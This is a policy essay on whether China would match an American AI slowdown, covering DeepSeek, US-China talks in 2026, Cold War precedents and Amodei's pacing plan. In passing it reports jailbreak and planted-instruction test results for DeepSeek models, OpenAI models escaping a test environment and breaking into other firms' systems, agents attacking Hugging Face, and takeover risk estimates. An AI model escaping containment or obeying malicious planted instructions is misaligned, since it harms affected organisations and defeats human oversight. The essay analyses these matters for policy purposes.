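DeepSeek succeeded despite China's testing and registration rules, and Moonshot and Zhipu have since done the same. Their success supports the view that regulation does not decide the race, but the Chinese rules deal mainly with what a model may say in public. CAISI's tests give an idea of what those rules leave out. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When it worked as an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was given. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

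DeepSeek had therefore put work into censorship but not into the kind of protection against misuse that American developers had built voluntarily. It may have caught up partly by doing less work on safety, but CAISI's figures cannot show how much time this saved.

### Whether DeepSeek copied

The evidence on copying in V3 and R1 is mixed. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The denial covers pretraining, and outsiders cannot check it because DeepSeek has not released the data.

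Copying cannot easily explain R1-Zero, which learned by answering questions and having its answers checked. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. Amodei, who had reason to belittle a competitor, took no position on the copying allegations and praised V3's engineering as innovative. He thought R1 was less original and essentially reproduced o1.

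The allegations about 2026 are better documented, but they concern later models and are easy to exaggerate. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, although Anthropic traced most of them to MiniMax. McGuire believes that copying has saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure.

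DeepSeek has stayed behind the American frontier. Either copying or a shortage of chips could explain this, so we can't tell from its position alone which is the cause.

### No American restraint to test

The United States had no pause and no binding federal safety law while DeepSeek was training V3 and R1, and President Biden's reporting order did not delay any training. American developers were working about as fast as they could, and a Chinese company was still only months behind them.

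Racing therefore does not guarantee a comfortable lead. If the gap narrows after Congress passes a safety law, the law will not necessarily be the cause, since the gap narrowed sharply in January 2025 without one. But the episode cannot show how restraint would have affected the gap. American companies might have been further behind, or DeepSeek might have had less to learn from.

The dates of the reasoning models show why this is hard to settle. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first American model of this kind, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a first version of its own, R1-Lite, by 20 November. DeepSeek may have learned from o1-preview what was possible and reproduced it within about two months. In that case, an American halt in the summer of 2024 would have delayed R1 as well. Or DeepSeek may already have been developing a reasoning model, since it had published the learning algorithm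 behind R1 earlier that year. A halt would then have let a Chinese company release the first reasoning model.

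## Judging whether China would reciprocate

If American frontier AI development slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Whether China would also choose to slow down is a separate question, and people often answer it confidently without knowing much about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls many conversations in which people around the AI industry admitted they were not experts on China, then defended American strategy by predicting what China would do.

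What China would have to do to reciprocate depends on the American measure. China could match a testing law by requiring its developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. To match a wait of 60 to 90 days, Chinese companies would have to keep their newest models out of their own research for about as long. To match a one-year halt, they would have to stop training. Evidence that China is willing to test its models is therefore not evidence that it would agree to a halt.

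### How much each kind of evidence binds anyone

The Chinese statements that get the most attention abroad are often the ones that bind nobody.

| Evidence | Whom it binds | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's speech | Nobody directly, though officials take their lead from it | An order that turns the words into a duty |
| A binding rule | Companies in China, which face penalties | Coverage of training and internal use as well as public release |
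| A company's pledge or practice | That company, for as long as it chooses | A costly decision, such as holding back a finished model |
| A scientist's research or opinion | Nobody | Regulators who require the scientist's tests |
| A diplomatic agreement | Both governments, but only to what the text promises | A limit that each side can check |

A piece of evidence is worth more if it would be much likelier in a China that was willing to reciprocate than in one that was not:

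new odds = old odds × (chance if willing ÷ chance if unwilling)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that China would match an American slowdown. A Chinese leader willing to do so might have a 90% chance of calling for humans to stay in control of AI, but an unwilling one might have an 80% chance, because the call commits them to nothing. Such a speech would therefore raise the estimate only to 22%. If a Chinese company held back a finished frontier model for months because of its behaviour in tests, and this were ten times as likely if China were willing to reciprocate, the estimate would rise from 20% to 71%.

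These probabilities are invented, but they show why speeches build confidence so slowly. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint became the better choice once a government thought its rival was more likely than not to restrain itself. A government starting at 20% would need about a dozen such speeches to reach that point if each were independent evidence, and more if they all came from the same leader, because those speeches would not be independent.

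### China's answer to the call for a slowdown

Americans had been calling for slower development for months before Amodei's essay of September 2026. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require it. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that these statements were covered by some mainstream Chinese media but prompted no official response or major policy debate.

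That changed when Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. It combined the proposal to slow down with requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and it named the Chinese Communist Party as the main authoritarian rival. Two days later, according to the Fortune article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. The commerce ministry made its charge of "technological hegemony" at the same time. Stan remarks that the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

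Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with how Americans talk about China and hardly addressed whether AI should develop more slowly. They consider this predictable, since the Party will always answer an attack on itself before answering a technical proposal that comes with it. The government's silence in the summer fits their account but only weakly supports it. Beijing may have kept quiet then simply because the earlier statements were less prominent.

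Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Others doubted that the plan could work. In private conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about the risks of frontier models and interested in pacing as one response. This is the most encouraging evidence in the article, but private remarks don't commit anyone to act, and Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider Chinese community is in no way embracing the idea.

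The belief that safety talk is a way to hold China back is widespread and has some basis, because Amodei's plan relies on keeping Chinese developers behind while American ones slow down. The researchers whom Qi (2026) quotes in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* told the Global Times that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who reject one share the aim of containing China. Anyone who believes that will see every American proposal as hostile. Yet the same researchers asked for more coordination between the major economies.

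Foreign coverage of the reaction shows how easily people mistake state media commentary for government policy. The phrase "Cold War script" came from the state-run Global Times, but Stan's headline attributed it to Beijing. Chinese state media stay within limits that the Party sets, so the phrase shows what officials are happy for people to read, but not that any ministry has decided to refuse an agreement. China Daily, which also attacked the essay, writes largely for foreigners. Even a foreign ministry spokesperson's reply to a journalist, though official, does not settle what China's negotiators would accept.

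Better evidence of resistance comes from people who advise the government. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. He was rejecting the slowdown itself, not Amodei's views on China, so his remarks are harder to explain as wounded pride. But he was speaking at a panel debate, and an adviser cannot commit the government either.

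### Loss of control and political control

During his visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control and called on the United States and China to prevent its misuse together. EconoTimes reported that he made a similar appeal in Shenzhen on 19 November. American readers will probably take this as a warning about AI systems escaping their developers' control. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asks whose control Xi has in mind.

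Lee argues that the main Chinese debate over AI is about control against speed, rather than safety against speed as it mostly is in America. The Party wants companies and local governments to adopt AI quickly, but it fears losing command of information and social order. Her best evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which sets out six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not for slower development.

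The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, a data leak or politically sensitive output.

Most of China's content rules are poor evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI, though American supporters of restraint sometimes cite them as proof that it takes such risks seriously. The tests that China has required since 2023 mainly check what a model says to the public. A model could give approved answers about the Party and still help a hacker or resist being switched off.

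China's existing AI rules matter because they have given it officials who know how to register and test models, and companies that are used to complying. Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that regulators first used these tools to protect existing controls on information, then applied them to the labelling of AI-generated content and to companion chatbots. They are now starting to regulate AI agents. Rules for agents cover a system's actions as well as the content it produces, so they could become the first binding Chinese rules with a real bearing on loss of control.

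The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, has also recognised loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats as risks in its latest governance framework. Recognising these risks does not by itself require companies to withhold anything.

The strongest Chinese warning of 2026 appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, a few days before the Shenzhen summit. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The warning clearly concerns loss of control, not online content. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion. It therefore calls for the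 same caution as the Global Times, even though *Qiushi* is much closer to the leadership.

Which part of the government is speaking also matters. According to SCSP, the security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration mostly favor control, while the national planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed. The latter two are carrying out a plan for adoption of devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Researchers who study frontier risks have some ties to the science ministry but far less influence than either camp. The armed forces show little sign of wanting restraint, and using AI in warfare has been one of their formal objectives since 2019.

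The adoption targets measure how widely people use AI, so Beijing could meet them with models a little behind the best. A limit on training frontier models would therefore hinder this plan less than it would hinder an American strategy built on having the best model. To accept it, Beijing would still have to believe that the limit bound the Americans too.

### What Chinese companies and scientists do

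Chinese scientists have done serious work on frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning of a dangerous ability and "red lines" that a model should not cross. It draws on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. The laboratory has also tested models for extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his own company's. Similar results in both countries would give negotiators some shared facts, which they lacked two years earlier.

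Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese work on AI safety, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This shows growing interest among researchers, but it is little evidence of what companies do, and AI research of every kind was growing quickly in the same period.

Company promises are mostly voluntary. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by an industry alliance. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result has ever led the company to delay a model.

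Chinese labs' conduct often looks worse than their promises. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with almost every malicious request in CAISI's jailbreaking tests, and Zhipu, despite its signature, looked for American models with weaker safeguards to copy, according to Anthropic. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow down.

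Chinese companies have reasons to leave catastrophic risk for later. SCSP notes that breaking the rules on politically sensitive content can endanger a developer's business now, while dangerous capabilities are a problem for future models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers in safety too, and that they expect to benefit from American companies' hard work on alignment and security. If so, Chinese companies may adopt a safety method once it is cheap and proven, but they will not slow down to help invent it.

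They may also worry less about a sudden loss of control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to develop gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. A Chinese official who expects gradual development would see little point in a 60-day wait designed to prevent runaway self-improvement. This difference may be shrinking, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both name human-level AI as their goal and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

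### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, failed partly because the delegations came to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, as Singer explains.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the overall relationship. One expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw this as an effort to redefine the relationship over the long term more than to strike immediate deals. After the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI.

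Chinese and US officials discussed AI again alongside trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position.

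The visit produced the clearest written record of the year. The White House and China's State Council each published a text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments promised a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports the same two commitments in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither side promised to test a model, delay one or limit its training.

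The two texts also use different names for the dialogue. The American one calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the difference does not prove that the two governments disagree about how powerful the systems are, or that they have agreed to manage superintelligence in the usual sense. The two sides had already agreed on a dialogue after the May summit, so treating this one as a new agreement would count the same dialogue twice.

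China welcomed the result two weeks after its foreign ministry had dismissed the American debate, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing could reject a slowdown and accept talks in the same month without contradicting itself.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This went further than the September texts, but it was not a promise from China. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement had specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear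 whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from reports of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement could reduce the risk of accidental war if both armed forces follow it, but it would not slow the development of AI models.

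These accounts come from the American side. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained open. Until the governments publish a text, nobody can say what the guardrails are or whether the two leaders understood them the same way.

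It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November, as promised in both September texts. On 17 November, two days before the summit, it was still due. Trump and Xi did discuss superintelligence in Shenzhen, and either government might count that as the promised exchange. But a conversation between two presidents cannot replace a meeting of specialists who can compare tests. A published agenda, a list of delegates or a date for the following round would settle whether the dialogue met.

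### Three ways to read China's position

The record supports at least three interpretations, and each leads to different expectations about what Beijing will do.

| Interpretation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is settled policy | Beijing rejects a mutual limit that leaves chips out, or changes nothing after a serious accident of its own | The government delays a Chinese frontier model for safety reasons |
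| Refusal is a reaction and may change | Beijing becomes more open when Chinese models behave dangerously or the pressure over chips eases | Beijing's position stays the same after both |
| Each side acts for its own reasons | China adds tests for dangerous abilities without asking for anything in return | China offers such tests only in exchange for chips, or drops them when America speeds up |

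People who think that refusal is settled policy can cite the foreign ministry, Gao Wen, the adoption targets and the armed forces' plans. But their case has a large gap, because Beijing did not have to answer an offer of mutual restraint from the American government in 2026. Trump did not want one, and he rejected new guardrails on the same day that the foreign ministry made its "fear-mongering" remark. If China refused a real offer, that would be much stronger evidence than its rejection of an essay by Amodei, an American executive.

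Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the refusal may be temporary. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, he argues that Beijing's reaction probably reflects geopolitics, including its fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. He thinks Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Geopolitics and the lack of such evidence are separate possible causes of the refusal, and each needs its own test.

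The evidence that export controls cause the refusal is mixed. China did try to use the Geneva talks to get the controls lifted, and its anger in September was partly about chips. But Washington tightened the controls again on 16 November, and three days later Xi was still calling for cooperation on safety. New controls evidently do not stop China from talking, though talk is weak evidence that it would reciprocate. Nobody has seen what China would do if the controls were relaxed, and Singer himself opposes trading chips for safety.

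China's view of its own strength may matter as well. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how Chinese leaders put economic stimulus first when ChatGPT made them feel behind, then became more confident after DeepSeek's success and promised to improve the country's AI laws. This suggests that China may be more willing to regulate its developers when it feels it has caught up than when it feels it is losing. But one shift is weak evidence, and a confident China might equally decide that it could win.

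Singer's prediction about dangerous models should be testable soon. If Chinese models are three to nine months behind, they should reach the level of the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 between October 2026 and April 2027. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit each new incident into a story they already believe about human-level AI, while China's leaders judge new evidence without assuming that story. An accident at a Chinese laboratory might therefore change more minds in Beijing than American warnings would. But a company or the government could keep an accident secret, so if none is made public by next summer, it will be hard to tell whether one happened.

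Sheehan proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. Instead, he expects each government to make its most important decisions at home and to reduce risks when it believes its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks can still help by spreading good testing methods and showing each side what the other is doing. Without such information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

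Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but they do not need to, because detailed questions will often reveal whether the officials have thought about it and started building safeguards. Sheehan would also share some technical methods, even with a rival. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, for example, would probably be worth sharing. He would not trade chips for more safety work from Beijing, since a government that does safety work only as a concession is unlikely to do it well.

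A weakness of this approach is that a country acting purely for itself counts only the harm it would suffer. Suppose one country must give up 3 points to adopt a safeguard that prevents an expected loss of 2 points in each of two countries. The safeguard is worthwhile for the two together, because it saves them 4 points, but neither would adopt it alone. They would adopt it only if they agreed to share the burden. Slowing down is this kind of safeguard, because the burden falls on the country that does it while both become safer. Sheehan concedes that his modest goals may not be enough if the technology develops badly.

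Even so, his interpretation fits the evidence of 2026 best. China has built an elaborate system of AI rules for its own reasons and has begun to extend it to agents. Its scientists test for extreme risks though no agreement requires them to. It has also accepted talks and an incident channel while rejecting a slowdown. If he is right, China may do some of what an American testing law would require, whether or not Congress passes one. But his interpretation gives no reason to expect that China would adopt a waiting period or a halt because America did.

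Opponents of those stricter measures can therefore fairly assume that China has not promised to match them and is not about to, but this doesn't mean it never would. The most informative sign would be a Chinese rule requiring developers to test unreleased models for loss of control and wait for the results before using them in research. No Chinese rule yet binds companies at that stage, which is the one that matters for Amodei's proposal.

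## What the United States can gain from restraint without a Chinese promise

American safety measures can bring benefits even if China never matches them. They can prevent accidents in American laboratories, produce safety methods that Chinese developers may adopt, strengthen advocates of caution in Beijing, and show that outsiders can check whether a company keeps to a limit. Each benefit depends on a condition that may not hold.

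### The benefits and what each one needs

American companies usually encounter new dangers first because they build the most capable models first. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the best Chinese models were still months behind. While the American lead lasts, a measure that makes American systems safer reduces most of the risk from the world's most dangerous systems.

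*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large this benefit could be. In its example, full-speed AI development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Limits on American companies alone reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The figures are illustrative and come from people who are much more worried than most, but the example shows that someone can expect a large benefit from restraint without expecting any help from Beijing.

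The benefit shrinks if Chinese developers respond by taking more risks. Suppose American and Chinese systems each carry a 20% risk of a global disaster, and that avoiding an accident in one country does nothing to prevent one in the other. The combined risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Halving the American risk lowers the combined risk to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. The whole gain disappears if Chinese companies see a chance to take the lead, cut corners and raise their own risk to about 29%. The measure also has to cover what companies do with models internally, because a rule about public release would not have prevented the July escape, which happened during testing.

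Safety research can help a rival even if the rival shares nothing in return. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that American companies might want to publish their methods for aligning and controlling models whether or not China does the same. Chinese developers could build these methods into open-weight models downloaded around the world. But developers may not use a method just because it is published. DeepSeek released R1-0528 with little protection against misuse, long after American developers had begun training their models to refuse dangerous requests. A method is likely to spread only if it is inexpensive and does not make a model less useful.

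American restraint might also help people in China who want more caution, because it would weaken the objection that Americans only want to slow China down. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States can influence China a great deal by being honest about what it has observed and how it is responding. Before the September talks, Chinese state television demanded that the United States first prove its rules were equally effective against American companies, and asked for third-party audits. A testing law with outside audits would meet much of that demand.

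This only works if the Chinese audience believes the restraint is genuine. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in September. Liu feels forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on if he stopped. A visible American slowdown would weaken that reason for racing. But he also believes that advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. If Anthropic holds back a model for safety, he may well conclude that the company is keeping the best AI for itself.

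The odds formula used above for Chinese signals also applies to American ones. A Chinese official might think there is a 20% chance that Washington would keep to a mutual limit. If Washington then takes a step that a sincere government would be three times as likely to take as an insincere one, the official should raise the estimate to 43%. If the official thinks a government seeking a monopoly would be just as likely to take that step as a sincere one, the estimate should stay at 20%.

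Finally, the United States could use limits on its own companies to develop the checks that a treaty would need. The July 2026 employees' letter, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI deliberately. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and giving intelligence agencies ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help. Chinese negotiators would want to know whether inspectors could catch a company that was hiding a training run. An evaluator working inside Anthropic shows only that outsiders can check a company that wants them there. A test data centre would provide better evidence if its operators invited experts to try to cheat the inspectors and published the results.

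### What earlier unilateral steps achieved

The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known theory of how one-sided steps can lead to cooperation. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one side in the Cold War take a series of small conciliatory steps. It should announce each step in advance, invite the other side to respond, and carry it out on schedule even without a promise in return. The other side should be able to check that the step has happened, and no step should leave the first side unable to defend itself. The steps can become larger if the other side reciprocates, but the first side should resist firmly if the other tries to take advantage. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

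By these rules, a testing law is a reasonable first step and a year-long halt is a poor one, because a halt could use up the whole American lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

President Nixon took a much larger step in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together, but 16 months later it accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Russia did not admit this until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's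 announcement.

Nixon's decision therefore helped get the Soviet Union to sign the treaty, but it did not lead the Soviets to restrain their own program. The treaty had no inspections, so Soviet leaders could cheat at little risk, and their scientists could assume that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon also gave up weapons that the United States hardly needed, since it had nuclear ones. Frontier AI is far more valuable than those weapons were, so a real American slowdown would be a more convincing signal than Nixon's, but it would also do the United States more harm if China cheated.

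The first President Bush got a much faster response. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without spending years negotiating a treaty.

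This is the best precedent for unilateral restraint, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. After the failed coup of August 1991, the Soviet government had its own reasons to bring scattered warheads under control and could not afford an arms race. Each country also kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Chinese AI developers are catching up and have no comparable reason to stop. There was also no system for inspecting the nuclear cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its share.

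The third case began in April 2022, when the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Russia had carried out such a test five months earlier and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. That December, 155 countries voted for the American position at the United Nations, and nine, including China and Russia, voted against it. More than 35 countries made the same promise within two years, but China and Russia did not.

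The moratorium on anti-satellite tests shows that a unilateral step can build an international norm without winning over the countries that matter most. The United States gave up little, because its forces had already shown that they could hit a satellite and did not need another test. Anyone with a telescope or good radar can also detect a violation. But nobody outside a laboratory can easily see whether a company has used a new model in its research, so a promise of AI restraint needs inspectors.

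These cases give little reason to expect China to match an American slowdown soon. Moscow responded quickly in 1991 because it already wanted cuts. Beijing could respond as quickly to an American measure if an accident in a Chinese laboratory had already made it want to slow down.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan is the leading current attempt to slow AI development without waiting for China. In his September essay, he warned that a more capable version of the group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

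| Who has to act | What the plan asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Outside evaluators inside the company and voluntary delays | Under way |
| Other companies in democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Support from several company heads, but no federal law |
| China and other authoritarian states | Coordinated pacing that each side can verify | Talks and an incident channel, but no limits |

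Anthropic has gone furthest with the measures it can take alone. During its 14-day wait, it will use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research on making models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety, security and alignment, including some of its most senior capabilities staff. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's six-week training delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so its main value is as an example to others.

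Amodei expects other companies to follow such examples through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. This could work well among American companies that want to hire the same people, but it gives a laboratory in Hangzhou much less reason to change.

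The second step needs other American companies and probably the government. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and testing, put evaluators inside companies and impose the wait of 60 to 90 days. He also wants an agency to block models that reach set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. In September he suggested limiting compute for capabilities research as an alternative, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh says this amounts to something close to a licence to train.

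Until China agrees to slow down too, the plan lets democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Bauschard quotes Amodei's reasons for this limit. If China took the lead, its developers would take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

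This is why Amodei also asks for tighter chip controls, which are meant to create time for the slowdown. According to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he believes his measures against China could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Anthropic has also argued that a secure lead would help safety talks with Chinese experts, though China's angry response to the essay is some evidence against this.

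In November Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He cited his worry about authoritarian states, the technology's great benefits, and his belief that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A week later he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). This position is softer than the essay's, though he still opposes a long delay by the United States alone.

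### Objections from both sides

Many Republicans think that even this plan gives up too much. Days before the September essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports that the day after the essay appeared, the House Speaker said Congress could not impose a moratorium because China "will overlap us". Both men opposed a halt, which Amodei does not propose. Johnson also invited the companies to meet with lawmakers and work out "the right balance", so he may be open to a milder measure.

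A stronger objection is that the plan cannot deliver the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so using their whole lead would usually gain them a year at most. The rest would have to come from chip controls that work better than they have so far, or from an agreement with China.

Critics on the other side think Amodei uses China as a reason to keep building. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of promoting an AI cold war and notes that he has called his own position on China hawkish. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the September essay by warning that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that the same kind of AI would obey the Chinese state.

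The contradiction is less serious than Bauschard suggests, because nobody knows which of these outcomes is more likely, and a careful government would prepare for both. But his criticism reveals a weakness in the rule that ties the slowdown to the lead. If China caught up, the rule would allow no slowdown, however dangerous the models had become. The only limit left would be Amodei's promise to stop if safe development proved impossible, and Anthropic would decide for itself when to act on that promise, with a great deal of its own money at stake.

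### Designs that limit the loss

Lawmakers who are unsure about the lead could give a measure an expiry date. If Congress imposed the 60 to 90 day wait for one year, a mistaken law would expire after that year unless Congress voted to extend it. But the date would be unrelated to the danger, so the law might lapse just as AI began to do most AI research. Companies could also hold back improvements until the law ended. No one can predict whether a later Congress would extend it. Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but repeatedly extended temporary powers in the Patriot Act.

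A conditional measure changes with the evidence. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting the risk each company may run to a level the United States could achieve on its own. The government would tighten the limit if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up. Their example is an average of about 1% existential risk per company per month. At that rate, three companies would create a combined risk of 40% over 17 months. If slower development stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, each company would have to cut its monthly risk to about 0.57% to keep the same total.

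They think the United States would have time to change course. They estimate that it leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, because China would have less to copy.

This design depends on judgements that people have reasons to distort. No one can measure a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe directly, and companies would press the assessors for low figures. If the limit depended on the American lead over China, American companies would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress to escape it. A Chinese company could end American restraint by training its models to do well on the tests that Washington watched. If Chinese companies hid their best models, the limit might stay in place too long.

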